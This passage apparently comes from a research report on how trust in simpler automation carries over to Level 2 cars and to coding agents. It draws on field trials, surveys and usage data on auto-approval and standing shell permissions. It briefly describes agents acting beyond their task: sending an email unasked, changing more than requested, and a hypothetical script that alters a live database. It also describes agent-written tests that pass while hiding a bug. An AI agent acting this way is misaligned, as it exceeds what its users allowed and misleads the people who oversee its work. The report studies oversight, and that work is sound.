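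| Names and advertising | Expectations are high before the car moves, and higher for some names than for others | Expectations fall where the driver sees the car fail, and last where she doesn't |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Attention lapses within minutes, even if the driver distrusts the car | Lapses continue, and practice doesn't cure them |

Overtrust on a first drive could come from the system's name or advertising as easily as from experience with cruise control. In an experienced owner, it could come from any of these or from complacency.

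### A month with a Level 2 car

The most direct evidence on complacency comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it lent people cars for about a month and filmed them driving. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues followed ten people in a Volvo with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds steering. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With cruise control alone, they were no more distracted than when driving manually.

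*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed those drives (group A) and added two more groups. The table shows the percentage of highway time that drivers spent handling phones, controls, food or other objects, and each group's total hours with Pilot Assist.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist hours, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist hours, weeks 3–4 |
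|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but more distracted in the second half of the month. The share of Pilot Assist time that group A spent with both hands off the wheel also rose from 0.5 to 6.2 percent, though group B almost never let go. With cruise control alone, no group's distraction changed by more than about two points.

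Complacency predicts a rise in trust like the one in groups A and B, whereas transfer from an older car predicts high trust from the first day. Of the 29 drivers, 22 had never used adaptive cruise control before the study.

In the 2024 analysis, the odds of hands-off driving rose about tenfold over the month, with a plausible range from 3 to 33. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports a larger increase, with drivers becoming 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel over the month. The 2024 analysis also includes a figure of about 17, but it compares the odds of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist to those in manual driving.

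All these figures come from very little driving. In the second half of the month, the ten people in group A used Pilot Assist for a combined total of one hour and drove hands-off for less than four minutes of it. In group B, the share of time spent distracted more than tripled, but distracted minutes fell from about 11 to about 9 because these drivers had nearly stopped using the system.

Some of the rise in distraction may also reflect a change in who was using the system. Suppose half the drivers are cautious and distracted 5 percent of the time, while the other half are relaxed and distracted 20 percent of the time. If both halves use the system equally, the group's average is 12.5 percent. If the cautious drivers then stop using it, the average rises to 20 percent, even though no driver's behavior has changed. Reagan and colleagues accept that the contrast with manual driving was probably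 exaggerated because cautious drivers gave up on the system.

Group C was distracted for about a third of its Pilot Assist time from the beginning. This is weak evidence against complacency, because its drivers averaged two hours each with the system in the first two weeks, compared with 10 to 15 minutes in the other groups, and may have become complacent before the halfway point. The researchers had also stressed the system's limits to groups A and B but its benefits to group C, which may have raised group C's expectations before the first drive.

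Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, found a subtler change in 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system and drove a Tesla for a month. If the driver does not seem to be steering, Autopilot shows a silent warning, then adds sounds, and finally slows the car and disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Warnings that stayed silent rose from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while warnings that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Around the silent warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from the road and the car's display rose by 9. By the fourth week, drivers also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended.

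These drivers had learned how long they could let go of the wheel before the warnings escalated. That takes some trust in the car, but also knowledge of the warning system, which is different from complacency. The measurements cover only the warnings and up to ten seconds before and after them, so they don't show how much hands-off driving rose overall. Drivers also varied widely, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

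### What people expect from a name

A system's name can raise a driver's expectations before the driver has seen how it performs. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* describes a survey of about 2,000 drivers in late 2018. Researchers told each driver the names of two Level 2 systems, picked at random from five, but not who made them. Nearly half thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called Autopilot, compared with a third or fewer for each of the other four names.

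The names were randomly assigned, so the difference must come from the names themselves or from what people already knew about the products. Many had probably read about Tesla's Autopilot in the news. The name also brings to mind the systems that fly airliners, so people may transfer their trust in those systems to the car. But one person in five thought hands-off driving was safe even with the modestly named Traffic Jam Assist, so some of the overtrust probably has nothing to do with names.

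IIHS later surveyed regular users of three of the five systems. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports the answers of 604 users, about 200 for each system. The table shows these answers alongside the results of the names survey.

| System | Thought hands-off driving safe, knowing only the name | Regular users comfortable treating the system as self-driving |
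|---|---|---|
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 48% | 42% |
| ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise (Cadillac) | 27% | 53% |
| Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | 27% | not surveyed |
| Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) | 21% | not surveyed |

The two surveys asked different questions, but their rankings are worth comparing. People who knew only the names expected slightly more of ProPilot Assist than of Super Cruise. Among regular users, however, Super Cruise drivers were more than four times as likely as ProPilot Assist drivers to be comfortable treating the system as self-driving, so the names can't explain most of that gap.

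Super Cruise's design might explain why drivers overtrust it. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods and uses a camera to check that they are looking at the road, while the other two systems require hands on the wheel. Advertising may also contribute. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song.

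The owners also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Both groups were mostly men, whereas ProPilot owners were about evenly split. Adjusting for age and sex would not make the groups comparable, because someone who wants to let go of the wheel has a reason to buy a car that allows it. The survey also left out owners who had stopped using their system, and these were probably the least trusting. It asked people only once, so it can't show whether they felt this way when they bought the car or came to feel it after months of uneventful driving.

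### What a first drive corrects

If names and news coverage raise expectations too high, driving the car should lower some of them. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry, none of whom had been in a Level 2 car before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted such a car in twelve situations. They then tried two models, driving for about 20 minutes, and repeated the ratings immediately afterwards and two weeks later.

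Trust rose in two situations that the cars handled well: keeping lane and distance on a highway (4.21 to 4.62) and hard braking by the car in front (3.49 to 4.04). It fell in five others, including curves (3.63 to 2.81) and a lane that ends (2.93 to 2.23), which none of the cars could handle. In the terms of the first section, the drivers' trust had gained resolution. The average over all twelve situations fell by only 0.2, so a single question about overall trust would not have shown most of the change.

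The participants may not have learned all this from driving. Their trust that the car would brake for a deer fell from 2.69 to 2.20, although none of them encountered a deer. Each had heard a presentation about partial automation, and an expert in the passenger seat explained the system.

The high ratings before the drive can't be due to complacency, and Walker and colleagues suspect media coverage caused them. But they did not report who had used adaptive cruise control, so trust carried over from it may have contributed.

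The drop in trust is compatible with the Volvo trials, in which two groups paid less attention over time. A driver may learn that the car won't brake for a deer and still watch the road less, because on most trips there is no deer. From minute to minute she relies on the car to keep its lane and distance, and experience raised trust in that situation.

### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Drivers look away from the road when they are complacent, but also when they find monitoring difficult. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) examined whether making drivers look at the road is enough to prevent a crash. On a test track, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that followed another vehicle almost flawlessly for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then swerved around an obstacle, either a garbage bag or a car-shaped balloon, about three seconds before the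 test car would reach it.

The first 30 drivers received only a general instruction to supervise. More than a third of them looked away for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Lapses this early fit the monitoring explanation, but the researchers had also told these drivers the car could handle the whole route, which gave them a reason to relax.

The test car braked for 30 of the 106 drivers. It did not brake for the other 76, but it warned them if they looked away too much. The warnings largely kept their eyes on the road, yet 21 of these drivers, or 28 percent, hit the obstacle while looking at it. Sixteen of the 21 had been told during half an hour of training that the car would not detect objects on the road. Reminders to hold the wheel did not help either. Among the trained drivers, 9 of the 30 who received reminders crashed, compared with 7 of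 the 30 who did not.

Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed expected the car to act. These drivers rated their trust in it at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and the others at 3.8. However, both groups gave their ratings after the event, and someone who has just steered around an obstacle is unlikely to say she trusted the car to do it. About half of those who crashed also said they had not noticed the obstacle until the vehicle ahead swerved, so some may have run out of time. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), none of 32 people in a simulator managed to stay in their lane when a Level 2 system reached its limit in a curve.

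When drivers did expect the car to act, the expectation had more than one source. One driver who crashed pointed out that the car had made no errors up to then. That would be complacency, developed over half an hour of driving. Others assumed that such a car must be able to cope. That belief could have come from Volvo's reputation, the news or their own cars. It was also hard to change. Of the 16 drivers whose car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the obstacle appeared, five still crashed.

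### Where transfer explains more

Transfer best explains mistakes that copy a rule from an older system. Neither boredom nor a long record without failures would explain why drivers in Gothenburg kept trying to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable. Transfer also fits differences between people who use the same car but have different past experience, such as the higher confidence of Nair's participants who had used Level 2. Reagan and colleagues mention another possible case, an on-road experiment by Naujoks, Purucker and Neukum in which drivers who already knew cruise control did more side tasks while using partial automation.

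Trust carried over from earlier cars does not explain why distraction grew over a month among drivers who were mostly new to cruise control, or why people who knew only the names had more confidence in Autopilot than in Traffic Jam Assist. It also does not explain why Tesla owners relaxed with Autopilot but not with FSD Beta. It could have contributed to the crashes on the Volvo test track and the high first ratings in the Netherlands, but neither study separated drivers by their experience with simpler aids.

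When someone who has owned a Level 2 car for months looks away from the road, complacency is a more likely reason than trust carried over from simpler tools. Carried-over trust should matter most in the first few drives, but that is also when its effect is hardest to separate from the effect of what the driver has heard about the car.

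## From code completion to coding agents

Coding tools can record what their users accept, approve and interrupt, which should make the move from code completion to agents easier to study than the move from cruise control to a Level 3 car. But programmers may check an agent's work less for reasons that have little to do with trust.

### One query, two tools

Suppose an online shop shows each customer her past orders, and a programmer has to leave out the cancelled ones. The page gets its list from a database query:

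```sql
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 4172
```

With code completion, he opens the file, finds the query and types `AND` on a new line. The tool suggests the rest:

```sql
AND status <> 'cancelled'
```

The symbol `<>` means "is not equal to", so the line looks right. But if the shop's oldest orders have no status, the query drops them along with the cancelled ones, because comparing a missing status with "cancelled" gives neither true nor false. A programmer who knows this rule has a good chance of catching the mistake. He is reading one line, in a place he chose, and nothing has changed yet.

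With an agent, the programmer writes a sentence asking it to leave cancelled orders out of the order history. The agent finds the same query in three places, replaces all three with one shared function, adds the condition, updates the tests, runs them and reports that they pass. He then gets a 140-line diff, a display of every changed line, covering six files.

The flawed condition is now one line among 140. There is also a mistake he can't find by reading any single line. One of the three places was a report on how many orders customers cancel, which will now always show zero. He never had to think about that report when he edited the order page himself.

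| Decision | With completion | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where to make the change | Programmer decides before any code exists | Agent decides; programmer sees it in the diff |
| How to write the condition | Tool suggests; programmer reads one line before accepting | Agent decides; programmer may read it among 140 lines |
| Which other pages to change | Programmer opens each file himself | Agent decides; programmer has to work out the effects |
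| Whether the change works | Programmer runs the page | Agent runs tests, some of which it wrote |

People and agents divide the work in a similar way in real sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

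In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' code, and more than half had difficulty reviewing large changes or spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

A programmer can check an agent's work less without trusting it more, because each check also takes longer (*c* in the earlier inequality). If he expects to lose six minutes on average to an unchecked error with either tool, he will spend five seconds reading a suggested line but not 20 minutes reviewing a diff.

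### When completion users first try an agent

If programmers' trust in code completion carries over to coding agents, it should be visible in their first sessions with an agent, before they can build trust by using the agent itself.

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, observed 20 students using a coding agent for the first time. The students already used GitHub Copilot, a completion and chat tool, at least once a week. In spring 2025, each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order. They did the same type of task with both tools, such as fixing a bug in a large existing project.

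The students completed 25 percent of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60 percent with the agent. Correct solutions took an average of 25 minutes of a student's own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent, though the Copilot average comes from only about five students. Eleven of the 20 students understood Copilot's output better than the agent's.

When checking Copilot's code, they always ran it themselves, but they tended to have the agent run the code and then explain what it had changed. One student asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and if so, why.

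This could be trust carried over from Copilot, since these regular Copilot users were relying on an unfamiliar agent whose work they understood less well. But the agent had just solved problems that many of them could not solve with Copilot, so they may have come to trust it during the session. It also ran in a web application that could execute code, so asking it to run the code was the easy option. All the students had used Copilot for some time, so the study had no comparison group without that experience. Randomizing the order of the two sessions doesn't solve this, because 40 more minutes with a familiar tool would hardly change anyone's opinion of it.

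The students rated the agent as more competent than a human programmer, but most did not want to use it instead of Copilot from then on. Some found it hard to control, and one was surprised to get ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. How much work they wanted to hand over did not depend only on how competent they thought the agent was, as was also true of the students whose agent sent an email unasked.

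*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared larger groups with and without earlier AI tools, but it studied open-source projects rather than people. One group had 401 projects that adopted coding agents with no sign of earlier AI use. The other had 117 that adopted agents after someone on the project had already used a code editor with built-in AI. The study estimated how each group changed relative to similar projects without agents.

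| Change after adopting agents | No sign of an earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of changes saved per month | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

If experience with simpler AI tools made developers accept more of an agent's code with less scrutiny, code quality should have suffered more in the second group. Complexity did rise slightly more there, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The true effect could range from about 18 percent less complexity than in the first group to 36 percent more. Complexity in the second group was also already elevated two months before the first recorded agent contribution, so agents can't explain all of the increase.

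The grouping is also unreliable for this purpose. Agarwal and colleagues identified earlier AI use by looking for settings files saved in the project. Developers can use completion tools for years without saving such a file, so the first group may include many people with long experience of completion tools.

How much autonomy developers give agents seems to depend more on the developer than on the activity. Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers explained 28 percent of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2 percent. If using code completion makes people more permissive with agents in every activity, the 28 percent would include that effect, along with those of skill, employers' rules and appetite for risk. Wu and colleagues also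 cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, in which those with more AI experience accepted more autonomy. So did those who were more tolerant of risk, and they may have tried AI tools sooner, which could explain the link with experience.

None of these studies isolates transfer. A randomized test like the earlier one for simple aids could do so by giving beginners either a good or a poor completion tool for a term, then giving them all the same agent. Without an experiment, researchers could compare programmers with the lawyers and managers who now use Claude Code, few of whom have probably ever used code completion. If programmers auto-approve more in their first sessions, transfer could be one reason, but so could their greater ability to judge and repair what an agent does.

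Programmers may also bring habits from completion, such as checking code but not actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, yet 61 percent of them often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent did, but the difference is not statistically significant. Reviewing code carefully therefore seems to do little to prevent careless approval of actions. The habit may come from completion, but it could also come from reviewing other programmers' code, a practice much older than AI tools.

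### How oversight changes with experience

There is much better data on what people do as they keep using an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 percent of their sessions on full auto-approve, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work from an instruction until the agent stops.

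The longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length between October and January, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

Anthropic suggests that auto-approval rises gradually because users' trust builds steadily. That is plausible, but cautious users may also have left, as some drivers probably did with Pilot Assist. Suppose 20 percent of new users always auto-approve, the rest never do, and nobody changes the setting. Departures alone would then explain the whole increase only if auto-approvers were about 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions.

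That ratio is large but plausible, because people with 750 sessions are very unusual. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Someone who stops to approve every command may well find the tool too tedious to use that often.

Some users may have wanted auto-approval from the beginning but taken a while to find it. Claude Code asked before each action by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift toward auto-approval may be people adjusting the tool to their preferences. The gradual slope doesn't rule this out, because the average across users would rise smoothly even if each user switched just once, at a different time.

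Users often have a newer model by their 750th session than they had at their 10th, so experience and model quality rise together. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only reason turns grew longer, because the increase was steady instead of jumping with each release. But the published curve is a seven-day average, and people need time to discover what a new model can do, so a series of model improvements might also produce a smooth curve.

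Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If errors become that much less likely, checking less may reflect well-calibrated trust.

Users may also become more skilled. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. A model judged expertise from the conversation, based on how well the user knew the subject of the task. Much of the gap comes from other differences, such as what people were working on. After adjusting for these, each of the four steps from novice to expert adds about 9 percent more actions, or roughly 41 percent in total. Experts also succeed more often, perhaps because they give clearer instructions and notice mistakes sooner.

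Knowing a project well may lead to closer checking. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), a study of 6,819 agent contributions accepted by open-source projects, core developers engaged more deeply in review than peripheral developers, who tended to accept changes even when verification was incomplete.

### From approving to watching

The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they let it work and intervene when something goes wrong rather than approving each step. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they had asked for.

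Part of the rise could follow automatically from auto-approval, since a user who approves each step can simply refuse one instead of interrupting. Let *a* be the percentage of turns that users interrupt when they approve each step, and *b* the percentage when they auto-approve. If neither rate changes with experience, and both kinds of session have equally many turns, then

$$0.8a + 0.2b = 5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6a + 0.4b = 9.$$

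The solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 21. Auto-approval would explain the whole rise only if it made people 21 times as likely to interrupt a turn. If it doubled the rate, interruptions would go from 5 percent to about 5.8 percent. Experienced users therefore probably interrupt more even within the same kind of session, either because they watch more closely or because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic estimates that the value of the average session rose by 27 percent between October 2025 and April 2026, so the tasks seem to have become more ambitious.

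Not every interruption is a sign of careful supervision. In Anthropic's classification, users interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context in 32 percent of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17 percent. If every user had the same mix of reasons, experienced users would interrupt to correct the agent or add missing context in only about 3 percent of their turns.

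Watching also protects against fewer kinds of error than approval does. If the agent starts rewriting the sales pages when the programmer asked about order history, he can stop it after a minute and lose very little. But if it runs a command that deletes old orders from the database, the command may finish before he has read it.

Users might compensate for greater autonomy by limiting what the agent can access. A programmer who gives it only a copy of the database has lowered *L*, the loss if an error gets through, and can sensibly require approval for fewer actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53 percent of developers restricted their agents' access. But those who granted more autonomy were no more likely to use such safeguards, and they tended to approve actions without close review more often. The survey relied on developers' own descriptions, but it found no sign that people generally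 make up for greater autonomy with stronger protection.

The usage data show that experienced users as a group rely on Claude Code more, but they do not show how much of this comes from growing trust or whether that trust is excessive. Following the same people from their 10th session to their 750th would at least rule out the explanation that cautious users simply stopped using it. Comparing their settings with the agent's error rate on their own work would help show whether their trust was justified.

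### Permissions that outlast a decision

Auto-approve applies to a whole session, but users can also give an agent standing permission to run particular commands. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set at least one such permission for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

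Most of these rules are very broad. Five percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through a general programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs.

A programmer may give a coding agent broader permission than he intends. Suppose he has approved the same Python test command 30 times in a week and, to stop the requests, writes a rule that lets the agent run any Python command without asking. Two months later, the agent writes a Python script that changes the shop's live database, and the rule lets the script run. This can happen even if he only ever trusted the agent to run tests.

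The rule also stays in force if he comes to trust the agent less after a bad week but forgets to delete the rule. A count of standing permissions therefore reflects both people's current trust and decisions they made long ago.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that 62 percent of users had either bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command. A single click puts a user in this group permanently. The share of sessions that began with permission checks off, 25 percent, is a better measure of what people were doing in June, but it counts sessions rather than people. If a tenth of users always turn the checks off, and each of them runs three times as many sessions as anyone else, they alone will produce the 25 percent.

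Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans have defaulted to an automatic check instead of asking the user about each action. A later rise in sessions without manual approval may therefore mean only that users kept the default.

### What developers say about trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them each year. Its surveys show whether stated trust has risen along with use, although several questions have changed over the years. The table combines Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) with earlier figures from its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) and from Tech Brew (2025). The 2026 figure for agents comes from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey of 1,100 people in April 2026.

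| Share of respondents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | question changed |
| Use AI agents at work | not asked | not asked | 31% | 59% |
| View AI tools favourably | over 70% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Distrust the accuracy of AI output | no figure | 31% | 46% | question changed |

Up to 2025, use rose while trust fell. The 2025 survey added a neutral answer to the trust question, which may have drawn people away from both the trusting and distrusting answers. That could explain part of the fall in trust, but not the 15-point rise in distrust.

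The pattern is less clear in 2026. Stack Overflow reports that more than 87 percent of respondents now have some level of trust in AI output, which it calls a huge increase, but its new question offered conditional answers. The most popular, at 48 percent, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose that answer without changing their mind. Only 7 percent trusted AI for many tasks including important work decisions, and 12 percent did not trust it for most tasks.

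Other answers suggest that worries have eased. Between the 2025 survey and the one in April 2026, the share who strongly agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy fell from 57 to 47 percent, while the use of agents nearly doubled. Favourable views of AI tools also recovered slightly. However, Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample of developers and that different people answer each year. The latest figures therefore do not support the claim that developers keep using agents more while trusting them less.

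The two trends were compatible even up to 2025. A tool that is often wrong can still save time if its mistakes are easy to find, and developers seem to keep it away from work where mistakes are hard to find. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. In April, 63 percent said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which draws on observation as well as a survey, also describes experienced developers who enjoy working with agents but prefer to stay involved.

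Trusting output that is easy to verify is a sensible rule for code completion, because nearly every suggestion is easy to verify. People who apply the same rule consistently should be more wary of an agent's larger changes, but a change can look verified when it isn't. In the shop example, the programmer sees the agent's tests pass, but they pass because every order in the test data has a status. The oldest real orders don't have one, so they disappear from the page.

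## Names, displays and training that mark a system as different

A maker can try to stop old expectations from carrying over by telling people, before or during first use, that a new system works differently. It could choose a more modest name, offer training, or have the system display explanations of its behavior. These measures should lower trust where the new system is weaker without lowering it where the system is reliable.

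Suppose a car handles 99 out of 100 stretches of clear motorway but only 60 out of 100 stretches of roadworks, and its new owner expects it to handle 95 of each. Her estimates are off by 4 and 35 points, a total error of 39. If a general warning lowers both estimates to 75, they are off by 24 and 15 points, so the total error is still 39. If a warning about roadworks instead lowers only her roadworks estimate, to 65, the total error falls to 9.

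### A separate voice for each component

One approach is to make the parts of a system seem like separate helpers. In the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues, 82 students set the lights in four simulated rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant in each room, each with its own name and voice. Every room worked perfectly for 12 rounds. Over the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40 percent of the time. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 before and after those failures.

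| Trust in | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, students lost trust only in the room that failed, so the design passes the test. But students' trust was more accurate with a single voice. They trusted the faulty room 44 points less than the working ones, close to the true difference of 40, compared with 18 points less with four voices.

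The voices made no significant difference to use, perhaps because students could easily set the lights by hand and at first used the assistants in only about a third of rounds. Human-like voices also carry a risk, because in Ross's experiment a good aid raised trust in a weak one mainly when people thought both aids were human.

A more direct approach is to show people how well each component performs. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw in which this feedback helped people tell the components apart. However, one bad component still lowered trust in the good ones.

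### Names and introductions

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) tested two ways of presenting the same Level 2 Cadillac. Ninety people who had never driven a Level 2 car were randomly assigned to learn about either "DriveAssist" or "AutonoDrive". Both sets of materials gave the same basic safety information, and neither contained anything false, but the DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits while the AutonoDrive materials stressed what it could do. The AutonoDrive video showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and its narrator read quickly through the limitations in a flat voice.

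Nearly everyone understood that they had to keep paying attention. But because of how the system was presented, the AutonoDrive group tended to be more confident in the car, even in situations the materials had not covered, and more willing to do distracting things while driving.

The researchers had predicted that about 35 minutes of motorway driving would narrow these differences, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which sponsored the study, reports that many of them persisted and some grew. After the drive, some participants were even more confident that the car could handle hazards that it cannot. A short drive on a quiet road gives people little reason to lower expectations that are too high.

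Lawmakers have focused on names and advertising. Since 2023, California has barred carmakers and dealers from naming or marketing a Level 2 feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. California also requires them to give buyers a separate notice of what the feature can and cannot do. In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements.

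There seems to be little good evidence of how these rules affect driving. The Cadillac experiment suggests presentation matters, but it changed the name, wording, pictures and tone of voice together. The names survey described earlier tested names alone, but only measured their effect on what people said they expected. A carmaker that adopts a modest name could still use pictures of a relaxed driver with her hands behind her head. A better test would compare owners who bought the same model shortly before and shortly after a name change, as long as the software stayed the same.

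A modest name could also encourage carry-over. "Assist" suggests something like cruise control. That comparison is useful for a Level 2 car, because the driver must supervise both, but for a Level 3 car it could mislead people into mistakes like those of the two Gothenburg drivers who responded to a takeover request by adjusting their grip.

How a system is introduced may affect people's behaviour as well as their opinions. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator study in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler used introductory materials to raise or lower people's trust in a Level 3 car. The group with raised trust spent more time looking at another task, responded more slowly to an urgent takeover request, and was more likely to crash.

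However, the introductions included different practice drives. Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022), in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, point out that the high-trust group practised taking over on an empty road, while the low-trust group practised in a dangerous situation that resembled the later test. The low-trust group may have crashed less because it had already practised handling a similar situation.

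Souders and colleagues gave all 134 participants the same practice and showed them a video about the driver's role at each level of automation and the limits of the Level 3 car they were about to use. Half saw a version that ended with a reminder to watch for hazards and be ready to take over, and the rest saw one that ended with the benefits that more advanced automation might bring.

The two endings produced no significant difference in trust and few differences in how people watched the road or took over control. The group that heard about future benefits said it felt more familiar with such systems. In both groups, people looked at the road less from one drive to the next. Because everyone saw the main part of the video, the study can't show whether explaining the levels helps. It suggests that a closing reminder adds little, and that practice may account for much of the effect in the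 German study.

### Knowledge, trust and behaviour after training

Training reliably teaches people facts about a system. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Twelve read owners' manuals, twelve read a short illustrated guide, and twelve used a simulator to practise eight situations that the systems handle badly, such as a stopped car or faded lane markings.

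Scores on multiple-choice questions rose by 49 percentage points with the manuals, 67 with the guide and 40 with the simulator. Within a week, everyone drove a real car with both systems and took the test again. The gains were then 46, 60 and 42 points, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real advantage for the guide.

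On the road, people who had read the guide switched on cruise control 1.45 times as often as those who had read the manuals, and lane keeping 1.4 times as often. Zhang and colleagues see this as safer use, but they counted activations without judging whether each one suited the road. A high count could come from a driver who switches lane keeping off before every sharp bend and on again afterwards, or from one who uses it in the wrong places. The study did not report a measure of trust, so it can't show whether the people who learned more about the limits also trusted the systems less.

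In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) had people ride in a simulated self-driving car while holding an emergency stop button. One version of the car could handle only one of five hazards, and the other could handle four. After the first ride, the researchers explained the car's capabilities and limits, for example that its cheap camera saw poorly in fog. Participants then rode in the same version again.

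| Version of the car | Trust before explanation | Trust after explanation | Needless stops before | Needless stops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles one hazard in five (21 people) | 32% | 65% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Handles four hazards in five (12 people) | 54% | 71% | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The explanation doubled trust ratings for the weak car and shrank the gap between the two cars from 22 points to 5, so it failed to lower trust in the weaker system. But people riding in the weak car stopped it more often in situations it could handle, which suggests less trust despite their higher ratings.

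The wording of the question may explain this. The researchers told participants that trusting a system meant trusting it to do what it was supposed to do, "as advertised". Someone who has just heard that the car detects things poorly in fog may give it a high rating when it fails in fog, because it behaved as described, even though she would be wise to stay ready to press the button.

Familiarity could also have raised the ratings. A comparison group of 15 people got no explanation, and their trust did not change significantly between rides. But their second ride was in a different version of the car, so their ratings don't show how a second ride in the same version would have affected trust.

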